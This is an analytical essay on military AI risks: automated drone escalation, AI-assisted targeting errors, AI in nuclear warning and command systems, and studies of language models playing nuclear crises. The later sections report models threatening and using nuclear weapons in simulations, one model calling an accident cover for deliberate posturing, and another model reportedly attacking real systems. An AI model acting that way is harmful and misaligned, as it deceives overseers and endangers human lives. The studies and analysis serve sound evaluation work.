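| 120 seconds | Upland sends 16 | 21 | 10 |
| 150 seconds | Lowland sends 32 | 21 | 42 |

After three minutes, the duty officer on each bank sees a screen full of hostile drones. Lowland's log starts with an intruder, while Upland's starts with two drones attacking one of its own that had drifted off course. Each side's decision-support software compares the pattern with past offensives and recommends shelling the other side's launch sites, where people are working.

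The spiral in the table depends on how many drones each side sends per attacker. The fighting grows if the product of the two numbers is above one and dies away if it is below one. Here it is 2 × 2 = 4. If Lowland alone had changed its rule, to one drone for every four attackers, the product would have been 2 × ¼ = ½ and the clash would have faded. One side can therefore stop the spiral without the other's agreement. But the same restraint would leave Lowland badly outnumbered in a real attack, so its generals might refuse.

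A stock exchange doesn't face that dilemma, because it can halt trading for everyone at once. It can also undo some of the damage, as in 2010, when exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No one can halt both armies this way, and deaths can't be undone. But drones take time to reach their targets, and they run out. Upland's next reply would call for 64 drones, and it has only 39 left. Programs attacking computer networks would face fewer of these physical limits.

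The analogy is weakest on who decides, because a market can crash without anyone choosing it, while a war usually requires leaders to order it and keep ordering it. So far nobody on the river has died, and governments have tolerated worse. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, but Pakistan protested and did not fire back. That was a single unarmed missile outside a crisis. If Upland's leaders already expected an invasion, the screen would seem to confirm it, and they would be basing their decision on information created by the machines' own reactions.

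Nobody has documented a flash war. The drone fleets in Ukraine aren't an example, because they belong to countries already at war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND Corporation, reported a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but one game with human players is weak evidence. Automated forces could plausibly start a skirmish that nobody wanted, but it would become a war only if frightened people escalated it.

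### Could AI prevent more errors than it causes?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Software can compare new satellite images with old ones pixel by pixel, for every site on a list, without getting tired. Palantir has since changed its software to re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, NDTV notes. A similar tool could have traced the claim about the Chinese ship back to its evidence and shown an officer that a chatbot had supplied it.

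This is a serious argument, and the human errors described in this section support it. People misjudged the *Yinhe*, the embassy in Belgrade and Iraq's weapons without using a chatbot. Software that saves hours of analysis could also give officers more time for checking.

They may not use the time for that. American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

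Software that makes targeting more accurate can still lead to more mistakes if it also increases the number of targets. As an invented example, suppose a staff without AI reviews 50 targets a day, 4 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors. One wrong target gets through every two days. Now suppose software lets the same staff review 1,000 a day and cuts the share of wrong targets to 1 per cent, but hurried reviewers catch only half of the errors. Five wrong targets get through every day. Each approved target is about half as likely to be wrong as before, but there are ten times as many mistakes. Showing that AI is more accurate than people is therefore not enough to show that using it would lead to fewer mistakes.

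Accuracy figures are scarce. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has probably improved since then, and the figures don't cover a person and the software working together, which is how armed forces use it.

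An exercise could measure that by slipping false reports and genuine warnings into the material, giving half the teams AI tools, and counting how many false reports each team acted on and how many real threats it dismissed. Organisers would need to repeat it under time pressure and vary whether the teams knew which reports a chatbot had written. Records from real operations would also help if they included the total number of AI-assisted reports and targets as well as the failures. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the ship and Minab cases, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

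Investigators could also run a simpler test by giving Palantir's revised software the Minab files as they stood on 27 February and checking whether it flags the school. Since its developers now know about that school, the investigators should add other sites with outdated records without telling the company which ones.

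## Could AI cause a nuclear launch?

AI seems more likely to contribute to a nuclear launch by misleading or frightening the people in charge than by firing missiles itself. As far as outsiders know, no country lets software order a nuclear strike, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control. But a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies on sensors, intelligence and advice, and AI can affect all of these even if states keep those promises.

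### From warning to launch

In the United States the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020). If an enemy fired intercontinental missiles, there would be at most about 30 minutes to check the warning and choose a response, as Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, explains. In simplified form, the process has four stages, and AI could enter at any of them:

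1. Detection. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes this stage as already semi-automated. AI could find fainter launches or filter out more false signals.
2. Interpretation. Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, comparing different sensors and considering the political situation. AI could combine this material and estimate how likely an attack is.
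3. Options. Commanders brief the president on possible responses. AI could draft the options, rank them or leave some out.
4. Launch. The president confirms the order with a code, and crews in silos, submarines and aircraft carry it out. AI could replace the president's decision, the crews' actions or both.

Only the last stage would give an AI the power that Skynet had. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks to decide in some crises. The time shrinks to minutes if a country plans to launch on warning, meaning before the enemy's missiles land.

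It is unclear how far AI has already entered this process. Shanahan, Project Maven's first head, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI integration as under way. Plans may have changed in between, but Shanahan and the Initiative may also mean different things by "AI in nuclear systems", which could be a program that schedules maintenance or one that assesses an attack. In his own article, Shanahan quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, telling senators in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority, which sounds closer to assessing an attack than to scheduling maintenance.

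### Petrov and Perimeter

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket engines. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

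A programmer could easily tell a system to be suspicious of very small attacks, and software can report that it is uncertain, so Klare's conclusion that machines are not capable of such doubts is too strong. But someone has to think of the right reason for suspicion beforehand. Petrov's reason would have been useless in November 1979, when American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got onto the live system. Officers dismissed that alarm after checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no missiles.

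Petrov also had no authority to launch anything. His superiors might have rejected the warning too, so we can't know whether his judgement prevented a war.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", in case a surprise attack killed its leadership before it could order retaliation. Someone would switch the system on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with Moscow, it would alert duty officers, who could order a counterattack without further instructions. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, call the launch semi-automatic but agree that a small number of human operators remained in the chain. According to Russian media reports that Klare cites, Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI.

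The officers could in principle have refused, as Petrov effectively did. But they would have been cut off from their government, with evidence of nuclear explosions and permission to fire, so they would have had little basis for refusing.

Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning. The system also required signs of explosions, which sunlight on clouds would not have produced. A machine that launched on warning would neither let a leader wait nor require signs of an explosion.

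### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would raise on average about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

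The general formula is

P(attack given an alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance of an attack that day, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The table shows what happens if engineers improve the detector, first on an ordinary day and then in a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000.

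| Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarm is real, ordinary day | Alarm is real, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 99.999% | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more credible, while detecting more attacks makes almost no difference. But even if false alarms fell a hundredfold, an alarm on an ordinary day would still be as likely to be false as real.

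A second sensor would help more. If a separate detector of the same quality also raised the alarm on an ordinary day, the chance that the attack was real would rise from 1 to about 99 per cent. This works only if the two detectors make mistakes independently. Software that merged satellite and radar data before anyone saw them could remove that independence, because one software error would affect both. The officers in 1979 could rule out an attack because they could check the sensors separately from the faulty display.

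The reassuring figures in the crisis column depend on the detector working as well in a crisis as on a quiet day. In a crisis, there may be more missile exercises, jamming and hacking, which could cause more false alarms. If false alarms rose to one day in 100, the 91 per cent in the first row would fall to 9 per cent. A leader would also have to estimate the day's chance of attack from intelligence.

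It is also hard to measure how accurate a detector is. Engineers have real data on launches, because countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites. But as Klare points out, they have no data on a nuclear first strike or the preparations for one, because the only nuclear attacks in history were the two on Japan in 1945. A program built to recognise an imminent attack would have been trained on war games and guesses.

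Operators can in principle measure a detector's false alarm rate, but confirming a very low rate takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that the detector gives a false alarm less than once in a million days, they would have to run it for about three million days, or more than 8,000 years, without a false alarm. Simulating those days would be faster, but would work only if the simulation included the kind of unusual event that would cause the next false alarm.

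A detector that gave a false alarm every 270 years instead of every 27 would still be much safer if officers kept checking it as carefully as before. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that AI could reduce human error and bias in a crisis but could also raise the risk subtly and without warning. Automation bias is one way that could happen.

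### The argument for automatic retaliation

In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" using responses that people had chosen calmly in advance. They worried that faster missiles and cyberattacks could leave the president too little time to respond, since some new missiles might reach their targets in as little as five minutes. If an enemy believed that it could destroy the American leadership before anyone gave an order, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it. They thought an automatic response would restore that threat.

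Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center at the time and described himself as one of the strongest supporters of military AI. Klare reports that he rejected the proposal at a conference that September, saying "No. We do not." He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision" and said the technology was immature.

The arithmetic supports him. If the first detector in the table launched missiles automatically, it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 27 years. Even with one false alarm per million days, the chance of an accidental war would be nearly 4 per cent per century. The benefit of automatic launch would be small for a country with missile submarines at sea, because the submarines would survive a strike on its capital and could retaliate later. Someone would still have to give the order, but a government can prepare for that with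 backup command posts and a clear line of succession.

The argument for automation is stronger for a government with few missiles, no secure submarines and a leader its enemies might hope to kill. North Korea is an example. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for a strike to follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't say that a machine would launch the strike, and the phrase may refer to standing orders for officers.

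Most governments seem to have little interest in handing over the launch decision, and Maas and colleagues found that few were seriously considering it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that proposing to do so would cause a public outcry. This is persuasive for ordinary times, but Perimeter shows that leaders who fear sudden death may delegate at least part of the decision.

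AI could also give governments a new reason to delegate nuclear decisions to machines. Edouard Harris, who co-founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, thinks governments are less likely to give AI control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. But in *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, he accepted that fear of AI-made disinformation might push them towards it. Leaders who can no longer tell real videos from fakes might rely on a machine to judge whether an attack is real.

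### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, shows that the seven governments' statements vary widely in wording. The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, when they pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch itself to warnings and advice. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in similar terms in May 2026.

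The other statements are narrower or vaguer. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. India made a similar statement in February 2026 and told a UN committee in October that humans should take the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports the principle and has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia says that human judgement plays a "decisive role" but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. Neither North Korea nor Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, is on the list.

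Russia's objection about definitions has merit, though it also serves Russia's interests. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also finds that terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop" lack shared meanings. Under such vague terms, Russia could keep Perimeter running and truthfully say that humans were involved in any launch.

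The United States and China added to these promises in September 2026, when they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement also covers conventional war, but a person who merely clicks "approve" would satisfy it.

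The two presidents met Vladimir Putin on the same trip. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, reported that the three reaffirmed in a joint declaration that a nuclear war should never be fought. The leaders also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no deadline or format for them, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

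Nobody can currently verify that a government is keeping its promise. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that limits on nuclear AI would be hard to check even with intrusive inspections. As with drones, a government could change the software an hour after the inspectors left. It would also be reluctant to show a rival its warning system's code, since the rival might learn how to fool the system. And inspectors couldn't tell from the code whether officers question the system's advice or approve it automatically.

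Some measures would be easier to check or would not need a rival's cooperation. Inspectors might be able to confirm that launch equipment has no physical connection to networks that run AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes technical "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems for ways they could fail.

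The promises still have some value. They give officials a reason to reject a proposal like Lowther and McGiffin's, and Congress has written a version into American law as a statement of policy. Leaders also have a strong interest in keeping the promises, because they would probably die in a war that a machine started by mistake.

### What a ban on automatic launch would miss

AI could affect how likely a person is to order a nuclear launch, even if every nuclear-armed state agreed that only a human could give that order and kept to the agreement.

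One way AI could cause a nuclear launch is through false intelligence. In the table, the same alarm from the same detector is 1 per cent likely to be real on an ordinary day and 91 per cent likely in a severe crisis. An intelligence report that wrongly persuaded a president that an attack was a thousand times more likely than usual could therefore make him believe an alarm he would otherwise have dismissed. The chatbot's false claim about the Chinese ship spread through an ordinary intelligence report. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that language models could shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if humans make every decision.

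Shanahan worries most that leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This precaution seems unusually easy to adopt because it requires no treaty, and it would give officers a reason to look for the original evidence. Disclosure would not help against a rival who faked a video of a president announcing an attack.

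Nuclear and conventional forces also share systems. The Pentagon has been building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to pass sensor data quickly between all its forces. In 2020 General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces, said that this network and the nuclear command system were "intertwined", although some parts of the nuclear system would have to stay separate. Klare fears that data from a conventional battle could automatically feed into assessments of the nuclear threat. For example, if software misread a movement of conventional missiles, the mistake could end up in a nuclear warning.

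The danger varies by country. Maas and colleagues note that Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and that its nuclear command system supports no conventional operations. China has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an enemy who attacked them in a conventional war might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons. An AI that chose targets for their military value might recommend such an attack without accounting for how China would interpret it.

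Kimball writes that India struck nuclear-related infrastructure in Pakistan during their 2025 war, and in June that year Ukrainian drones damaged Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with a nuclear strike. These cases suggest that leaders do not treat every such attack as the start of a nuclear war, but neither country lost enough weapons to doubt that it could still retaliate.

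AI surveillance could create that doubt. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to strike back after a surprise attack, so countries hide some missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around. Shanahan warns that AI that can reliably find and track these weapons could undermine a country's confidence that it could retaliate.

Suppose a country has 50 missile trucks, and a rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The rival should expect five trucks to survive and has only about a 1 in 200 chance of destroying them all. If better surveillance raises the chance for each truck to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 61 per cent. Most governments would still find a 39 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation unacceptable. But the country with the trucks might not want to rely on its rival being deterred,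 and could decide to fire early in a crisis or let local commanders launch without approval from the capital. Either choice would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even though a human would still control the launch.

Such surveillance may be a long way off. The sea is very hard to search, and Maas and colleagues cite arguments that there are too few reliable images of mobile launchers to train software well. The country with the trucks can also use decoys, and a single new disguise might fool the software about many trucks at once, so the rival could never be sure of the 99 per cent. However, that country doesn't know how good its rival's surveillance is, and cautious planners may assume the worst. A rumour of a breakthrough could therefore cause some of the same harm as a real one.

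## What do language models do when they play out nuclear crises?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises often threaten to use nuclear weapons, and in some games they use them. How often they do so depends so much on the game's design that no single rate describes them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model tested in three studies, almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in one study and nearly always did in another.

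### The first war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five models in charge of invented countries: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and built up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked anyone. Nuclear attacks were rare, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one. In the scenario that began peacefully, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base.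 GPT-4-Base justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it", but OpenAI had not trained that model to follow instructions or avoid harm.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. Players could recommend 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting an AI weapon do the targeting. The models were particularly bad at simulating disagreement, and their simulated advisers hardly ever argued. Describing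 every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to a team's choices.

### A nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) followed two nuclear powers through a long crisis, which neither of the studies above did. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

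A turn went like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would actually do. The two did not have to match.
4. Both actions took effect at the same time, so neither side could see the other's choice before making its own.
5. Any action at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

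The models chose their actions from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each option but not the number used to rank it. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level of escalation. A tactical nuclear strike here means an attack on a military target with a smaller nuclear weapon.

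| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a nuclear signal or threat | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% (one game) | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

Payne describes the second row as actual use of tactical nuclear weapons, but the row includes every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of those actions are only threats of a larger attack. The true rates of use may be somewhat lower, because a model that made such a threat without firing anything would still be counted.

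Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. It did so on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would be annihilated. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action, which an accident then escalated to all-out nuclear war. In one of these games it ordered several strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on the capital and other population centres.

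Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A model could have told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, as a government might over a hotline, but it could also exploit the confusion. In one game Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide "cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". After a model took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated on the next move only about a quarter of the time.

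The models made no concessions in some 650 choices, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action they took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they did 45 times. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence without conceding anything.

Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules and briefings discouraged concessions. A side lost territory if it conceded and its opponent pressed on, and the final score did not count the dead. According to one briefing, allies would defect to the rival if the leader appeared weak. A model that followed these instructions had little reason to concede, so its refusal is weak evidence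 of what it would recommend to a government that wanted to avoid a war.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

Many people know this study through the claim that AI models recommended nuclear strikes 95 per cent of the time. An AI-generated summary from the OECD, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), says the models "chose to deploy nuclear weapons in 95%" of the scenarios.

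The 95 per cent figure is the share of games (20 out of 21) in which both sides made nuclear signals. These could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. King's College London's own notice, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), accordingly refers to signals and threats.

Some of the confusion comes from the study itself, because Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which at least one side reached the level of a tactical strike. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses the figure in this second sense and gives the count as 20 of 21 games. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 faced each other for 40 turns and never went beyond the mildest nuclear signal.

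Neither version gives the share of choices that were nuclear strikes. An average game had about 16 turns and 32 choices, and one choice was enough for the game to count. Payne lists 28 cases in which a model acted at or above the level of a tactical strike and the game then continued. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11 per cent. That is far below 95 per cent, though still a lot of nuclear strikes and threats by the standards of real crises.

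### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seemed almost too restrained. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. When the game had a fixed last turn, it reached that level in all eight games and won six of them. Its games against Claude show the same reversal. Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline.

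One of the deadline games was a race for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical strike and won. In other games, its opponents had noted that it often threatened stronger action than it took, and they took its final threats for bluffs.

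Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure, since a model that shows restraint in an open-ended game may not do so when it faces a deadline. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening scenarios. In one, the enemy was plotting to overthrow the government, and the model was told that "all options must be considered", which could have encouraged a nuclear strike even without a deadline. The mineral race is better evidence, because its briefing mentioned neither an enemy nuclear attack nor the survival of the state.

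### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, which they could repeat, instead of running the long game. Their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published by CSIS and the company Scale AI in August 2026, contains 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model must recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The other 75 concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

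In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it, although an earlier version of Claude had reached the level of a tactical strike in most of Payne's games. One likely reason for the difference is that a model answering a single question has no opponent to respond to and no losing position to escape.

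The country mattered more than the added sentences. On average, the eight models gave nuclear answers 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent of the time when they advised the United States. This difference could come from prejudice picked up in training, or from knowledge of how these states behave, since some do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

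When models answered each crisis prompt five times, with nothing changed but the order of the options, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others.

The benchmark's rates describe a model's tendency to escalate over thousands of answers. They don't show that a model will answer the same prompt the same way each time. For DeepSeek, which had one of the highest rates, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced a non-nuclear answer.

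Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it is asked about a certain crisis. If five officers ask it separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. An officer who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is typical. More consistent answers would solve this problem, but they could still be bad advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the benchmark and also chose nuclear use most often.

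A model may also show a tendency on only one kind of question. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. This is one reason for some caution about Payne's descriptions of the models' characters, such as Claude the "calculating hawk". Another is that the descriptions are based on 14 games per model, and the same two models rarely played the same scenario twice.

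### Changing the answer

Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves a good deal to chance. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users could make a model escalate less by changing this setting or the instructions. They repeated the peaceful scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and used the same scoring, in which a peaceful action subtracts 2 points and a nuclear attack adds 60.

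Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before each move cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Each change takes a minute and needs no technical training, so Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

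The study covered only one small model, with ten runs for each change, and even the calmer versions escalated over the 14 days. The score also doesn't show whether a country achieved its aims, so we can't tell whether the model's decisions improved or only became milder. If fewer than 50 words can calm a model, a similarly short instruction could probably make it more aggressive, and an officer who reads the model's advice may never see that instruction.

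The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision in an imaginary contest over a resource. Only their side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the two sides were level and in 40 per cent when its side was already winning easily. In Japanese, these figures fell to 17 per cent and zero. When its side was about to lose, the language made little difference.

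In further tests with Claude Sonnet, the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it more often brought up the moral consequences and the millions of lives at stake, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that how Japanese writing treats nuclear war may have shaped this reasoning, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this against the training data.

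The gap between the two English results for the side that was winning easily, 40 and 93 per cent, is less exotic but at least as troubling. Both results came from the same model in the same scenario. The only difference was an added instruction to write all its analysis in English, which the model would presumably have done anyway.

Language had no clear effect on five of the nine models, which launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2 was one of them, and its results across the three studies differ enormously:

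| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reached the level of a tactical strike in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| Crisis questions from Jensen and colleagues | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent's contest, in English | Launched in all 90 runs |

These results use different measures, so averaging them would be misleading. The last test also removed nearly every reason for restraint, because the other side could not retaliate and the model was told only to win. But any one of these results alone would give a badly mistaken idea of how the model behaves.

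### What can such games show?

The models may have been playing a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic simulation because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. People who would never harm anyone destroy cities in board games, and a model that has read thousands of war stories may choose a move that fits those stories. Rivera and colleagues hid the simulation from their models, which helps only if the models believed the prompt. But a model's belief that a situation is fictional is a weak safeguard, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real systems.

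Fixed menus of answers also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 19 per cent of the crisis answers. For arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. With the original menu they could only cooperate or refuse, so they may have looked more hostile to arms control than they are. The benchmark's menu also left out options an adviser could suggest in a real crisis, such as asking for better intelligence or telephoning the other government.

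Of these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with people, and its models are now old. Teams of experts that chose a de-escalatory action in the first half of the game had a 65 per cent chance of doing something aggressive in the second, compared with between 73 and 86 per cent for the three models. Nobody has run Payne's tournament with human players, so we can't tell how much of the models' aggression in it comes from the models and how much from the game. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders feared for their own lives and countries. Students playing for territory under the tournament's rules might use nuclear weapons freely too.

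None of these results can be turned into a probability of nuclear war, since no government has announced plans to let a chatbot decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but he adds that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often.

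Studies with very different designs have found that such advisers give unstable answers, so this finding seems more reliable than any particular rate of nuclear strikes. A defence ministry could account for this by testing the exact system it plans to use, with its own instructions and documents, and asking each question many times in different words.

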